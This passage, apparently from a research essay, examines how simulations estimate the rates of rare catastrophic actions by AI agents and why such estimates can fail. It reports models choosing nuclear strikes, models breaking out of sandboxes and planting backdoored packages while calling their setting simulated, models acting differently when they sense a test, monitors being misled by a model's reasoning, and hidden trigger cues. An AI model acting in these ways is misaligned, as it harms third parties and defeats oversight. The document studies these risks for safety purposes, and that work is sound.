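so the best possible judge does at least this well. The judge in OpenAI's test was right 50.5% of the time. Even if no better judge could exist, $\delta$ could still be as large as 1 percentage point. That is a thousand times the retrained storage agent's deletion rate. To detect a difference of one in 100,000 in this way would take something like ten billion comparisons.

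The judge was probably far from the best possible. The real endings came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which misbehaved more in most categories, so a perfect judge should have done better than chance even if every tool reply had been flawless.

A more basic limitation is that the comparison covers only ordinary work. If no employee's agent erased a production database in 120,000 runs, the test has no real outcome of that kind to compare with a simulated one. The simulating model's aids are also weakest as the agent nears such an action, so the model has to make up replies. The original run contains no replies to commands that the first agent never gave, and the database of past commands has few or no close matches. Running commands in a copy of the code still works for local files but not for another company's servers.

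How much unrealistic tool replies affect the estimate depends on the target action. If the company counts an attempt to delete the records as soon as the agent issues the command, only the replies before that command need to be realistic. An attack on another organisation takes hundreds of steps, each depending on what the previous one returned, so the invented tool replies in Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents are a serious limitation.

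### Invented crises

Researchers have no logs of the worst outcomes to start from, so they write the whole situation themselves. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 language models. In 4,800 of them, a model led either a biological laboratory or a country at war and repeatedly chose from a fixed list of actions, one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. The model could ask a superior for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the superior always refused. The other 9,600 simulations followed up on catastrophic choices to test whether the model would lie about them.

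A second language model described the results of each action. The researchers told it to report a bad outcome 75% of the time to put the first model under stress. Most of the models took the catastrophic action in at least some scenarios, at rates between 13% and 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios.

In further experiments with one of the models, GPT-4o, how often it took the catastrophic action depended on settings the researchers had chosen. It did so more often when the updates were more negative or the action seemed likely to be more effective, and less often when the stated consequences were worse. Adding an option to abandon the task made the action substantially less common. When the researchers told GPT-4o to get permission first, it took the action in only a handful of every 1,000 simulations per scenario.

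The experiment shows that models could choose such an action without being told to, and which pressures made GPT-4o more likely to do so. It doesn't establish how often models would do so in a real war room, because nobody knows how often a real one would resemble the scenario. Xu and colleagues say their conclusions may not carry over to real deployments.

Newer crisis simulations have the same difficulty. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline but 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, so a tester who left out the deadline would have described it quite differently.

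Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used real countries and far more scenarios. They collected 380,560 multiple-choice answers from eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The models recommended actual use in fewer than 2% of answers. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions.

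When the researchers added a "none of the above" option to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of the crisis answers and 39% of the others. When they did, they mostly proposed a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The original percentages therefore depend partly on which answers the questions allowed. There are enough answers that chance has little effect on the overall averages, but collecting more would not show how closely the questions resemble a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues say that the benchmark does not approximate real use and has no correct answers for comparison.

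### Checking a simulation against reality

Calculator hacking was common enough for OpenAI to discover that its forecast was 21 times too low. At 35 incidents per 100,000 answers, a sample of 700,000 real conversations contains about 250 incidents. The researchers could count these, trace the error largely to the environment and correct the software.

Nobody can check a simulator's estimate against the real rate of a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose one simulator puts the chance of losing the records at one in ten million per errand and another puts it at one in a billion. A million real errands without a loss would hardly favour either, since that outcome has a probability of at least 90% under both. The company would need tens of millions of errands to tell them apart, and if the first simulator is right, it would probably lose the records during those errands.

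A good record on common behaviours is only weak evidence about rare ones. OpenAI's median error was a factor of 1.5, but the error in one category was a factor of 21, and nobody would have known which category without real counts. A catastrophic action is also more likely than a common one to depend on unusual replies, which a simulator has had the least chance to get right.

The company can still check parts of the chain that leads to the catastrophe. If the retrained agent skips the retention rules in 1% of real errands, 10,000 logged errands should contain about 100 cases, enough to test whether the simulated agent skips them equally often. The next step toward the catastrophe is much rarer, so the company has to rely on the simulation for it.

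The company can also force a particular reply instead of waiting for the simulator to produce it. In the example of the full temporary disk, the testers can make the simulated service reject the archive command every time. A few hundred reruns would show that the agent then deletes the records about 10% of the time. According to the company's logs, the real service rejects the command once in 1,000 errands. Multiplying the two rates gives one deletion in 10,000 errands by this route, and this estimate doesn't depend on how often disks fill up in the simulator.

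This works for any reply that somebody has thought of and that appears in the logs often enough to estimate how likely it is. If the new provider has never rejected an archive command, the reruns can still show what the agent would do after a rejection, but the company has to ask the provider's engineers how likely a rejection is, or plan as if one will happen.

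## Policies that behave differently when simulated

Every estimate so far assumes that the policy acts in simulation as it would in the real case. For example, when the company forces the simulated service to reject an archive command, the company learns something only if the agent responds as it would to a real rejection.

A policy responds only to its context, so if a simulated context matches a real one token for token, the agent is equally likely to delete the records in both. That probability can change only if the texts differ. Some differences change the task itself, such as the missing page of retention rules. Others hint at a test without changing the task, such as a customer named "Test Customer 1" or a colleague who always answers within a second. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

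Let $t_s$ be the share of simulated errands that the agent takes for tests, and $t_r$ the share of real errands that it takes for tests. Suppose it deletes the records with probability $p_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and $p_R$ when it thinks the errand is real. The measured rate minus the true rate is then

$$\left[t_s p_T + (1-t_s)p_R\right] - \left[t_r p_T + (1-t_r)p_R\right] = (t_s - t_r)(p_T - p_R).$$

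The error is zero if the agent thinks real errands are tests as often as it thinks simulated ones are, or if this belief doesn't affect what it does.

Suppose the agent believes that 60% of simulated errands and 5% of real ones are tests. If it deletes the records in 0.1% of the errands it believes are tests and 4% of those it believes are real, the company measures a deletion rate of 1.7% in simulation when the true rate is 3.8%. If the agent is instead careless in tests because nothing seems to be at stake, and deletes the records in 4% of supposed tests and 0.1% of supposedly real errands, the company measures 2.4% when the true rate is 0.3%. About two thirds of the real deletions then happen in the 5% of real errands that the agent mistakes for tests.

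### Real systems taken for simulated ones

During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each tool output from that run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real after only three of its actions (about 1%). It described the evidence as simulated 72% of the time and did not address the question otherwise. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but it seldom did so during the task.

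Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether it is in one may lean towards thinking it is.

A model can also treat a real system as part of a test without calling it simulated. When Anthropic interrupted Opus 4.7's transcript with questions, the model said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to get in. It tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the exercise's organisers.

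### Anthropic's full replication

The reruns described earlier began partway through a transcript that already contained harmful conduct. Anthropic also built simulations that started from the beginning. In these, an AI auditor gave models security exercises on a realistic simulated internet. Models could solve the exercises only by going outside the permitted systems. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious such as a backdoored package, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Anthropic reports 150 runs.

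Two other scenarios tested related behaviour. One gave models coding tasks they couldn't finish without probing the boundary of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The other was a simplified version of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in the security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
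| Attempt to leave the sandbox | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack on the simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in an environment that encourages cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore bring out attacks in a model inclined to them, which makes the zeros in the last row more informative than they would be alone.

The 82% is harder to interpret because in every severely harmful run of the security exercise, the model regarded its situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated.

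Anthropic notes that messages from the simulated people can read as if a language model wrote them. If the models misbehaved only because they had noticed they were in a simulation, their rate of misbehaviour on a real network could be close to zero. The auditor also tries to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raises the rates above those in a fixed environment.

But Mythos 5 had said the same thing on the real internet and done real damage. If it never does severe harm when it believes that everything is real, its real rate of severe harm is $t_r p_T$. The replication shows that $p_T$ is at least 82% in this scenario, but it doesn't estimate $t_r$, the share of comparable real cases in which the model would think it was in a simulation. We can't estimate $t_r$ from one real transcript either, particularly one that came to light because something went wrong.

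The replication also doesn't establish that the model is harmless when it believes the situation is real. Because 82% of Mythos 5's runs were severely harmful, there were at most 27 runs in which it accepted everything as real and did no severe harm. Even 27 harmless runs out of 27 would leave a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the rate of severe harm when the model believes the situation is real.

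The model may instead decide to attack first and then call the setting simulated to justify it. It would then make this claim whenever it attacked, even on a real network. Some evidence from the original incident supports this. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether it might be causing real harm. It said it might be in 27% of answers when told that the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and only 7% of the time did it stop or scale back. In the earlier reruns, too, signs that the system was real had changed what the model said far more than what it did.

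A model's statements that its actions are harmless can also mislead a grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions in the real Mythos 5 incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed it. A tester who uses a similar monitor to count harmful runs could miss most of them for the same reason.

The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate. Anthropic found that the two newer models concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation. Even when they did reach that conclusion, they did severe harm less often than Mythos 5. This second difference suggests a real change in behaviour, since it doesn't depend on how often each model concluded it was in a simulation.

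### How much recognising a test changes behaviour

To measure the effect of evaluation awareness, researchers need to know that a change in behaviour comes from recognising a test rather than from another difference between prompts. One solution is to train a model to behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use Python type hints more often in test-like contexts. Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of data a piece of code handles. The researchers then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often.

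A model that never mentions a test may therefore still have noticed it. Recognition may influence the model's reasoning without being named, or, as *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* points out, it may bypass the written reasoning altogether. But the researchers trained these differences into the models, so the size of the differences can't be used to estimate how strongly an ordinary model reacts.

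An ordinary model's behavior varies with the kind of test it takes a prompt to be. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B on prompts from FORTRESS, a safety dataset. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described it as a test of its boundaries. Both kinds of run count as "aware", so a tester who pooled them could find little average effect even though awareness went with large changes in opposite directions.

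Some measurements find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being watched and how often it complies when it thinks it isn't. By contrast, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and AISI which found that newer open models mention being tested more often, which inflates their measured safety.

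A gap below 1% is reassuring for a behaviour that occurs in a tenth of runs, but not for the retrained storage agent, whose deletion rate is one in 100,000. A shift of half a percentage point would be 500 times that rate.

Evaluators already have to decide whether to trust their results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

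### A cue that testers cannot produce

In the examples so far, a policy recognizes a simulation by something in it. A policy could also behave differently only when it sees something that no simulation contains. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well unless its context contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a published number of 2,048 binary digits, the product of two large primes that nobody has disclosed. The model can easily check a proposed pair by multiplying, but a tester would have to find the primes before showing them to the model.

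Running such a policy more times in simulation doesn't help, because none of the simulated contexts contains the cue. Importance sampling over inputs doesn't help either, because the proposal distribution can't produce the cue. Even a tester who knew that the primes were the cue couldn't supply them to trigger the policy. But somebody may one day publish the primes, and every copy of the model that reads them would then misbehave.

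Nobody knows how long the primes will stay unknown. Cook reports in *New RSA number factored* that the largest number factored so far from the same family of challenges has 862 binary digits. By his security estimates, one with 2,048 would take about nine billion times as much work. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that in December 2026 British officials confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms in current use, without naming them.

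The example is hypothetical, but the same problem arises with any cue that a policy can check more easily than a tester can produce. The date is a milder case, because a tester can type a future date into the context but can't supply the real news that would accompany it.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explores a way around this, also based on an idea of Christiano's. The tester describes a dangerous situation instead of producing it, for example "the context contains the factors of RSA-2048". The risk from that situation is roughly

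$$P(\text{the description comes true}) \times P(\text{harmful action} \mid \text{the description is true}).$$

A forecaster could estimate the first probability. Estimating the second requires understanding the model's internal workings well enough to predict how it would respond to a text that nobody can show it. The post treats this as an unsolved problem.

### Simulation as part of a game

A policy or its designer may also anticipate the simulation and adapt to it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a game in which Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. If she lends the money and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps Alice's money. Bob gains more when the robot defects, so Alice refuses to lend and neither gains anything.

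Alice can now pay $2,000 to learn exactly what the robot is about to do. If the robot always cooperated, she would save the fee and trust it blindly, which would make defection profitable again. With these payoffs, the game therefore settles into an equilibrium where Alice simulates the robot 80% of the time and trusts it blindly the other 20%, and the robot cooperates 98% of the time. Both players do much better than they would without simulation.

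This breaks down if the robot uses random numbers that Alice can't predict. Simulation then reveals only the probability $q$ that it will cooperate. Her expected gain from lending, in thousands of dollars, is

$$20q - 100(1-q) = 120q - 100,$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above 83.3%. Bob can lower the robot's cooperation rate almost to that level and still get the loan. But Alice then gains too little to recover her $2,000, so she stops simulating, and without simulation she refuses to lend.

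Rerunning a language model with fresh random numbers lets the company estimate the probability of a deletion, but not predict whether one will happen tonight. If the company accepts any deletion rate below 2%, someone tuning an agent to pass has no reason to make the rate much lower.

Simulation can still help if Alice has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can secretly choose terms under which each side gains only $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but she loses only $25,000 if it defects. Full trust is now her better choice only if $q$ is above about 88%. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot at that level, and Alice gains enough to make cheap simulation worthwhile. The robot must not be able to tell which terms she chose. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning only the probabilities never helps in a game where the robot can observe her choice before acting.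 The storage company could do something comparable by keeping erased files in a recycle bin for thirty days without the agent knowing.

A language model isn't necessarily a player in this sense, because ordinary training doesn't choose its deletion rate to exploit a particular test. But a tester can't rule out the possibility by assuming that models can't keep to a chosen rate. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* found that current models can take an action at a low rate when asked.

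Large samples still limit the damage. Suppose a policy acts with a fixed probability $p$ in each run and can't distinguish $N$ tests from $M$ real uses. The chance that it passes every test and then acts at least once in real use is

$$(1-p)^N\left[1-(1-p)^M\right].$$

Suppose a policy misbehaves independently with probability $p$ on each run. Whatever $p$ is, the chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once in real use can't exceed 25% if there are as many tests as real uses, or about 3.5% if there are ten times as many. A company that uses the policy for 35 errands a year over ten years would need 3,500 test runs to get the lower figure. These limits no longer hold if the policy can tell tests from real uses.

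### Making the difference harder to see

The most direct remedy is to make simulated contexts resemble real ones. OpenAI's simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, looked like tests no more often than real conversations did. Simulations in which an agent could cause a catastrophe are harder to disguise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. Adding convincing file names to an absurd request may therefore achieve little. A real emergency could also seem implausible, and the model might then mistake it for a test.

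The same study eliminated models' awareness of being tested by removing instructions that told the models to reflect on themselves. But this changes the context in which the tester wanted to measure how often the model takes the action. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, removing one such instruction made blackmail much rarer, but it may have changed more than the model's suspicion of a test.

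Testers can also ask the model to sort a mixture of simulated and real cases. If it can't tell them apart, $t_s$ and $t_r$ should be close, but rare exceptions could still determine the rate of a rare action. Suppose one real errand in 1,000 contains something that convinces the storage agent it is real, no simulated errand does, and the agent deletes the records in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The true deletion rate is one in 10,000 and the simulated rate is zero, yet a sorting test with 1,000 errands of each kind would include only about one of the convincing errands. The model may also judge differently once it is working on a task, as Mythos 5 did with the evidence that its copies recognised.

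A model's activations could provide evidence that its answers don't. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to use type hints in tests, then altered its activations so that it behaved in tests as it did elsewhere. They derived the direction for this change from the model before that training, so the method didn't require seeing the trained behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

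That result would be expected if awareness had been holding the misbehaviour back, but suppressing those features could also have weakened the model's caution directly. A tester who only counts harmful runs can't tell these two explanations apart. Hua and colleagues could check their result because they knew how their model behaved outside tests, but no such record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

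It is also unclear whether the tools measure awareness. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separates test prompts from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, the direction correctly ranked a random pair of one test prompt and one real message more than 70% of the time. But it barely predicted when a model would mention a test (the correlation was below 0.19), and for four of the six models it did no better than a random direction.

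The prompts may explain part of the separation, since a standard benchmark question looks different from a casual message. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and genre separately and found that such detectors responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts. If a storage errand were written like ordinary office work, the detector could therefore miss that the agent had recognised it as a test. The tester also can't build a detector for a cue like the factors of RSA-2048, because they have no example of it.

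## Whether an unrepeatable catastrophe has a probability

Suppose a simulation has none of the faults described so far, so its replies are faithful and the agent behaves in it as it would in reality. The company can then measure how often the storage agent deletes the records over a million reruns, but it may want to know about the one night when the agent will move them to the new provider. For a few hours only one copy of the records will exist, and if the agent deletes it, the company will have to close. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a one-time event has a probability at all, and their answers affect what the company can infer from its reruns.

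### Probability as a property of a series

In his 1940 lecture *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises held that a single event by itself has no probability. He defined the probability of a result as its limiting share within a *collective*, an infinite sequence of observations with two properties. The share of each result approaches a limit as more observations are counted, and that limit stays the same in any subsequence that a betting system could pick out. A betting system here is a rule for deciding whether to count the next observation using only its position and the earlier results. Von Mises refused to apply his theory to whether Napoleon really existed, because that is an isolated fact.

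Critics objected that no real sequence is infinite. Von Mises replied that geometry uses infinite lines even though no real line is infinite.

Reruns from a fixed prefix come close to his ideal. If the original agent deletes the records in 2.9% of reruns, the rate is the same among reruns that follow a deletion and among every seventh rerun. The company's real errands may not meet that ideal. If every seventh errand falls during maintenance and the agent deletes more often then, the deletion rate among those errands is higher than in the whole log.

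The company could place the move to the new provider in several series: this agent's tasks, all moves between providers, or all nights when only one copy of something existed. Von Mises accepted that one event can have different probabilities in different collectives. On his theory, a question about the probability that the agent loses the records that night is incomplete unless it specifies a collective.

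### Using a frequency only once

People often act on frequencies in single cases. In the lecture manuscript *MS 472 (1903)*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce imagined a woman afraid to board a steamer. He thought it a good argument to tell her that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of chances shows what is wise in an individual case, because the theory applies only to the long run.

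Peirce gave a harder example in 1878. A man must draw one card from either of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery, and he will never draw again. Peirce wrote that it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack. Yet if he draws the black card from it, no fact about that one draw makes his choice the right one.

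Peirce answered that a logical person cares about more than their own fate. If everyone in the man's position chooses the mostly red pack, most of them will be happy, and he should choose as a member of that community. Likewise, if ten thousand companies each make a move like this one and all pick the agent with the lower deletion rate, fewer of them will close.

This answer weakens as the catastrophe gets larger. A disaster that ended humanity would also end the series of decisions over which good and bad luck were supposed to average out. Peirce admitted that nothing guarantees the community will last, and asked only that we hope it will.

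Hans Reichenbach, who also defended the frequency view, treated a single-case probability as shorthand whose meaning comes from a statement about a series. He recommended choosing the narrowest class of cases for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest classes are nearly empty for a human clerk, but the company can gather many cases of the storage agent acting in one exact context by rerunning it there.

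### Tendencies and their conditions

Karl Popper gave up the frequency theory in the 1950s because of cases like this one. Someone mixes two or three throws of a fair die into a long series of throws of a die loaded to land on six a quarter of the time. The share of sixes in the series is a quarter, but few people would say that a fair throw has a one-in-four chance of landing on six. Popper concluded that probability belongs to the conditions that produce a result. He called it a *propensity*, a tendency that exists even if the conditions occur only once.

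The propensity account fits a language model unusually well, since the model's weights and context determine an explicit probability for each next token. The agent's choice on the night of the move would therefore have a propensity. But a computer program generates the random numbers used to pick tokens, and someone who knew the program's starting number could work out in advance what the agent will do. The propensity to delete is 2.9% only if the conditions leave out the starting number, and is either 0 or 1 if they include it. A person therefore still has to decide what counts as part of the situation.

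Another difficulty is that some conditional probabilities run from effect to cause. About 69% of the original agent's deletions come from runs that skipped the retention rules. That is a valid conditional probability, but a deletion has no tendency to make the agent skip the rules earlier. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this problem, and *The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve both difficulties by restating propensities in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. This account suits a simulation, where the company can set each cause, but it helps less with the move itself, because the company doesn't know which causes will be present.

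### Degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, treated probability as a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets the person would accept. Suppose a manager pays $3 for a ticket worth $100 if the agent deletes the records, and $98 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $101 and pay $100, so the manager loses $1 whatever the agent does. People whose beliefs obey the rules of probability won't accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

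The argument doesn't depend on repetition, so on this view the move has a probability, as any other event does. However, consistency alone allows almost any probability. A manager who is 97% sure of a deletion can be as consistent as one who puts the chance at one in a billion.

De Finetti showed how frequencies come in. Suppose someone thinks the order of the results is irrelevant, however many runs there are, so that two deletions in the first two runs are exactly as likely as two in the last two. Their probability for any particular sequence of $n$ runs with $k$ deletions must then have the form

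$$\int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, dF(p).$$

They reason as if the agent had an unknown deletion rate $p$, with $F$ describing their beliefs about it. As they observe more runs, their forecast for the next one moves towards the observed share of runs with a deletion, unless their initial beliefs $F$ excluded that share.

It is hard to deny that the order of reruns from one prefix is irrelevant. It is harder to decide whether the real move belongs in the same sequence, so that swapping it with the 500th rerun would make no difference. Anyone who thinks it does should expect the real agent to behave as the simulated one did, but a person can also consistently think the real situation is different in kind and not expect this.

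### The reference class problem

An event's *reference class* is the set of cases someone groups it with to give it a frequency. Suppose the retrained agent deletes the records on one errand in 100,000, while moves between providers lose data once in 2,000, whoever carries them out. The move that night belongs to both classes, and there are no statistics on moves by this agent.

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability. A propensity depends on the choice of conditions. A theory of belief that requires only consistency escapes the problem, but gives no guidance on what to believe about the move. If the theory also requires beliefs to match a frequency, people have to choose which frequency. Hájek proposed treating probabilities as conditional from the start, so the company would always give the probability of deletion given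 some description of the night. That makes the figures well defined, but the company still has to decide which one to act on.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that replacing propensities with degrees of belief doesn't help, because it doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain the beliefs. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who forecasts many cases at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A company that forecasts the risk of 100,000 errands could check its forecasts separately for large folders and for month-ends, then correct them for the groups where they are wrong. The move provides only one outcome to check a forecast against, and that outcome comes after the decision.

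### A repeatable choice in an unrepeatable situation

Even if an unrepeatable loss has no probability, the choice that would cause it arguably does, because the company can run the same policy in the same context as often as it likes.

The reply is right about the agent's choice. Von Mises, Popper and de Finetti could all accept a rate measured from enough reruns in one context, though they would disagree about what it means. The reference class problem also nearly disappears. An insurer can keep adding details about a customer until nobody else fits the description, but the description of the agent is practically complete once it includes the weights, the settings and the text of the context. It leaves out only the random numbers and small numerical effects on shared servers.

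But the risk of a loss also depends on which context arises and whether the command does permanent damage, and reruns don't measure either of these. The company can count how often each context comes up in ordinary errands, but for the move it has to rely on its beliefs about what the agent will read that night, which might include an error message the new provider has never sent.

Suppose the company is 99% confident that the real context will resemble the simulated one, in which the agent deletes the records once in ten million runs. It gives the other 1% to the possibility that something nobody has identified makes the agent delete them half the time. If the deletion would certainly be permanent, the probability of losing the records is

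$$0.99 \times 0.0000001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \approx 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. That is 50,000 times the measured rate, and practically all of it comes from the 1%. Improving the agent until it never deleted anything in the simulated context would leave the figure at 0.5%.

More harmless runs lower the 1% probability that a trigger exists only if the simulation would include any trigger present in the real world. If it would, each harmless run halves the odds that a trigger exists, and after 16 runs the possible trigger adds less to the probability of catastrophe than the ordinary rate does. If the simulation would leave the trigger out, harmless runs are equally likely whether or not one exists, so the probability stays at 1%.

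| Chance that the simulation would reproduce a trigger, if there is one | Probability of loss before any runs | After 10 harmless runs | After a million harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.051% | 0.050% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.0005% | 0.00001% |

In the middle row, ten runs are nearly as informative as a million. The remaining risk is that a trigger exists but is missing from the simulation. After a million harmless runs, the upper bound of about three in a million is still correct, but only for the simulated context.

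The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1%, which has no measurement behind it. With one in a million instead, the probability of loss would be about six in ten million. Past errors of simulators provide some evidence. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21 in one of 20 categories, so large errors do happen, but the error in this example is a factor of five million. How well a chatbot's record applies to a storage agent is another reference class problem. The company shouldn't treat the 0.5% as a finding. The calculation still shows that the reruns alone don't justify a figure anywhere near one in ten million, unless the company has reason to put the chance of a trigger below about one in five million.

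Peirce observed that describing a belief takes two numbers, the probability and the amount of knowledge behind it. If the agent had deleted the records in 5,000 of a million relevant runs, the company would also put the risk at 0.5%, and another harmless run would hardly change the estimate. But in the example with the trigger, a single fact from the provider's engineers could move the estimate to 50% or to one in ten million.

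### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general version of this argument about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument behind an estimate is sound, $r$ the risk that the argument gives, and $u$ the risk if the argument is unsound. The overall risk is then

$$s\,r + (1-s)\,u.$$

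A safety report gives only $r$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose $r$ is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues support an error rate of one in a thousand by citing an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. They say an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Their example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the physics and knew what was at stake, but they left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the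 4 to 8 they had predicted.

Reruns rely on the theory that a policy's choice depends only on its context, settings and random numbers, which is fairly secure. The model behind the estimate includes the simulator and the choice of starting context, and the company could easily leave out something important, as Castle Bravo's designers did when they ignored lithium-7's contribution to the yield. Calculation errors include bugs in the grader and importance weights computed from the wrong sampling settings.

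Unlike the example with the trigger, this formula doesn't require anyone to say what the mistake might be, so $u$ is hard to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. One of their cases suggests that $u$ can be very small. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put the risk of converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step would add up to a 0.3% chance of an error overall. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than the analysis had assumed, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived. They corrected this flaw and got a bound below one in a trillion, so the original conclusion seems to have been right even though the argument for it was unsound.

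If the argument behind a one-in-a-billion estimate is flawed, the true risk could be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be far higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. An agent with permission to delete the only copy of the records does have a plausible mechanism for causing a catastrophe.

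They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk rises to about one in ten million.

A second, independent argument for safety reduces the unknown part of the risk. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Another million reruns in the same simulator don't count as an independent argument, because they share the simulator's mistakes. Removing the agent's permission to delete comes much closer to being one, because that protection doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will do.

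### One cause and many copies

Independence matters in the same way when many copies of one agent are at work. Suppose 1,000 companies make the same move on the same night, each with a copy of the agent, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the records. If the copies fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

If the 1,000 copies' failures are perfectly correlated, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them fail and a 99.9% chance that none does. The expected number of failures is one, the same as if the copies failed independently. An insurer that can pay for a few lost archives but not for a thousand would much prefer independent copies, but if even one failure would be a catastrophe, perfect correlation is far better.

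Failures among real copies are probably partly correlated. Suppose a shared fault makes every copy fail with probability one in 2,000, and each copy otherwise has its own one-in-2,000 chance of failing. The risk per copy is still almost exactly one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one failure is 39%, and the chance that all fail is about 0.05%.

Copies of the AI that draw fresh random numbers act independently once their contexts are fixed. Any correlation between their actions comes from what those contexts share, such as a faulty update from the provider or a news story that every copy reads, so rerunning the policy from one context can't reveal it.

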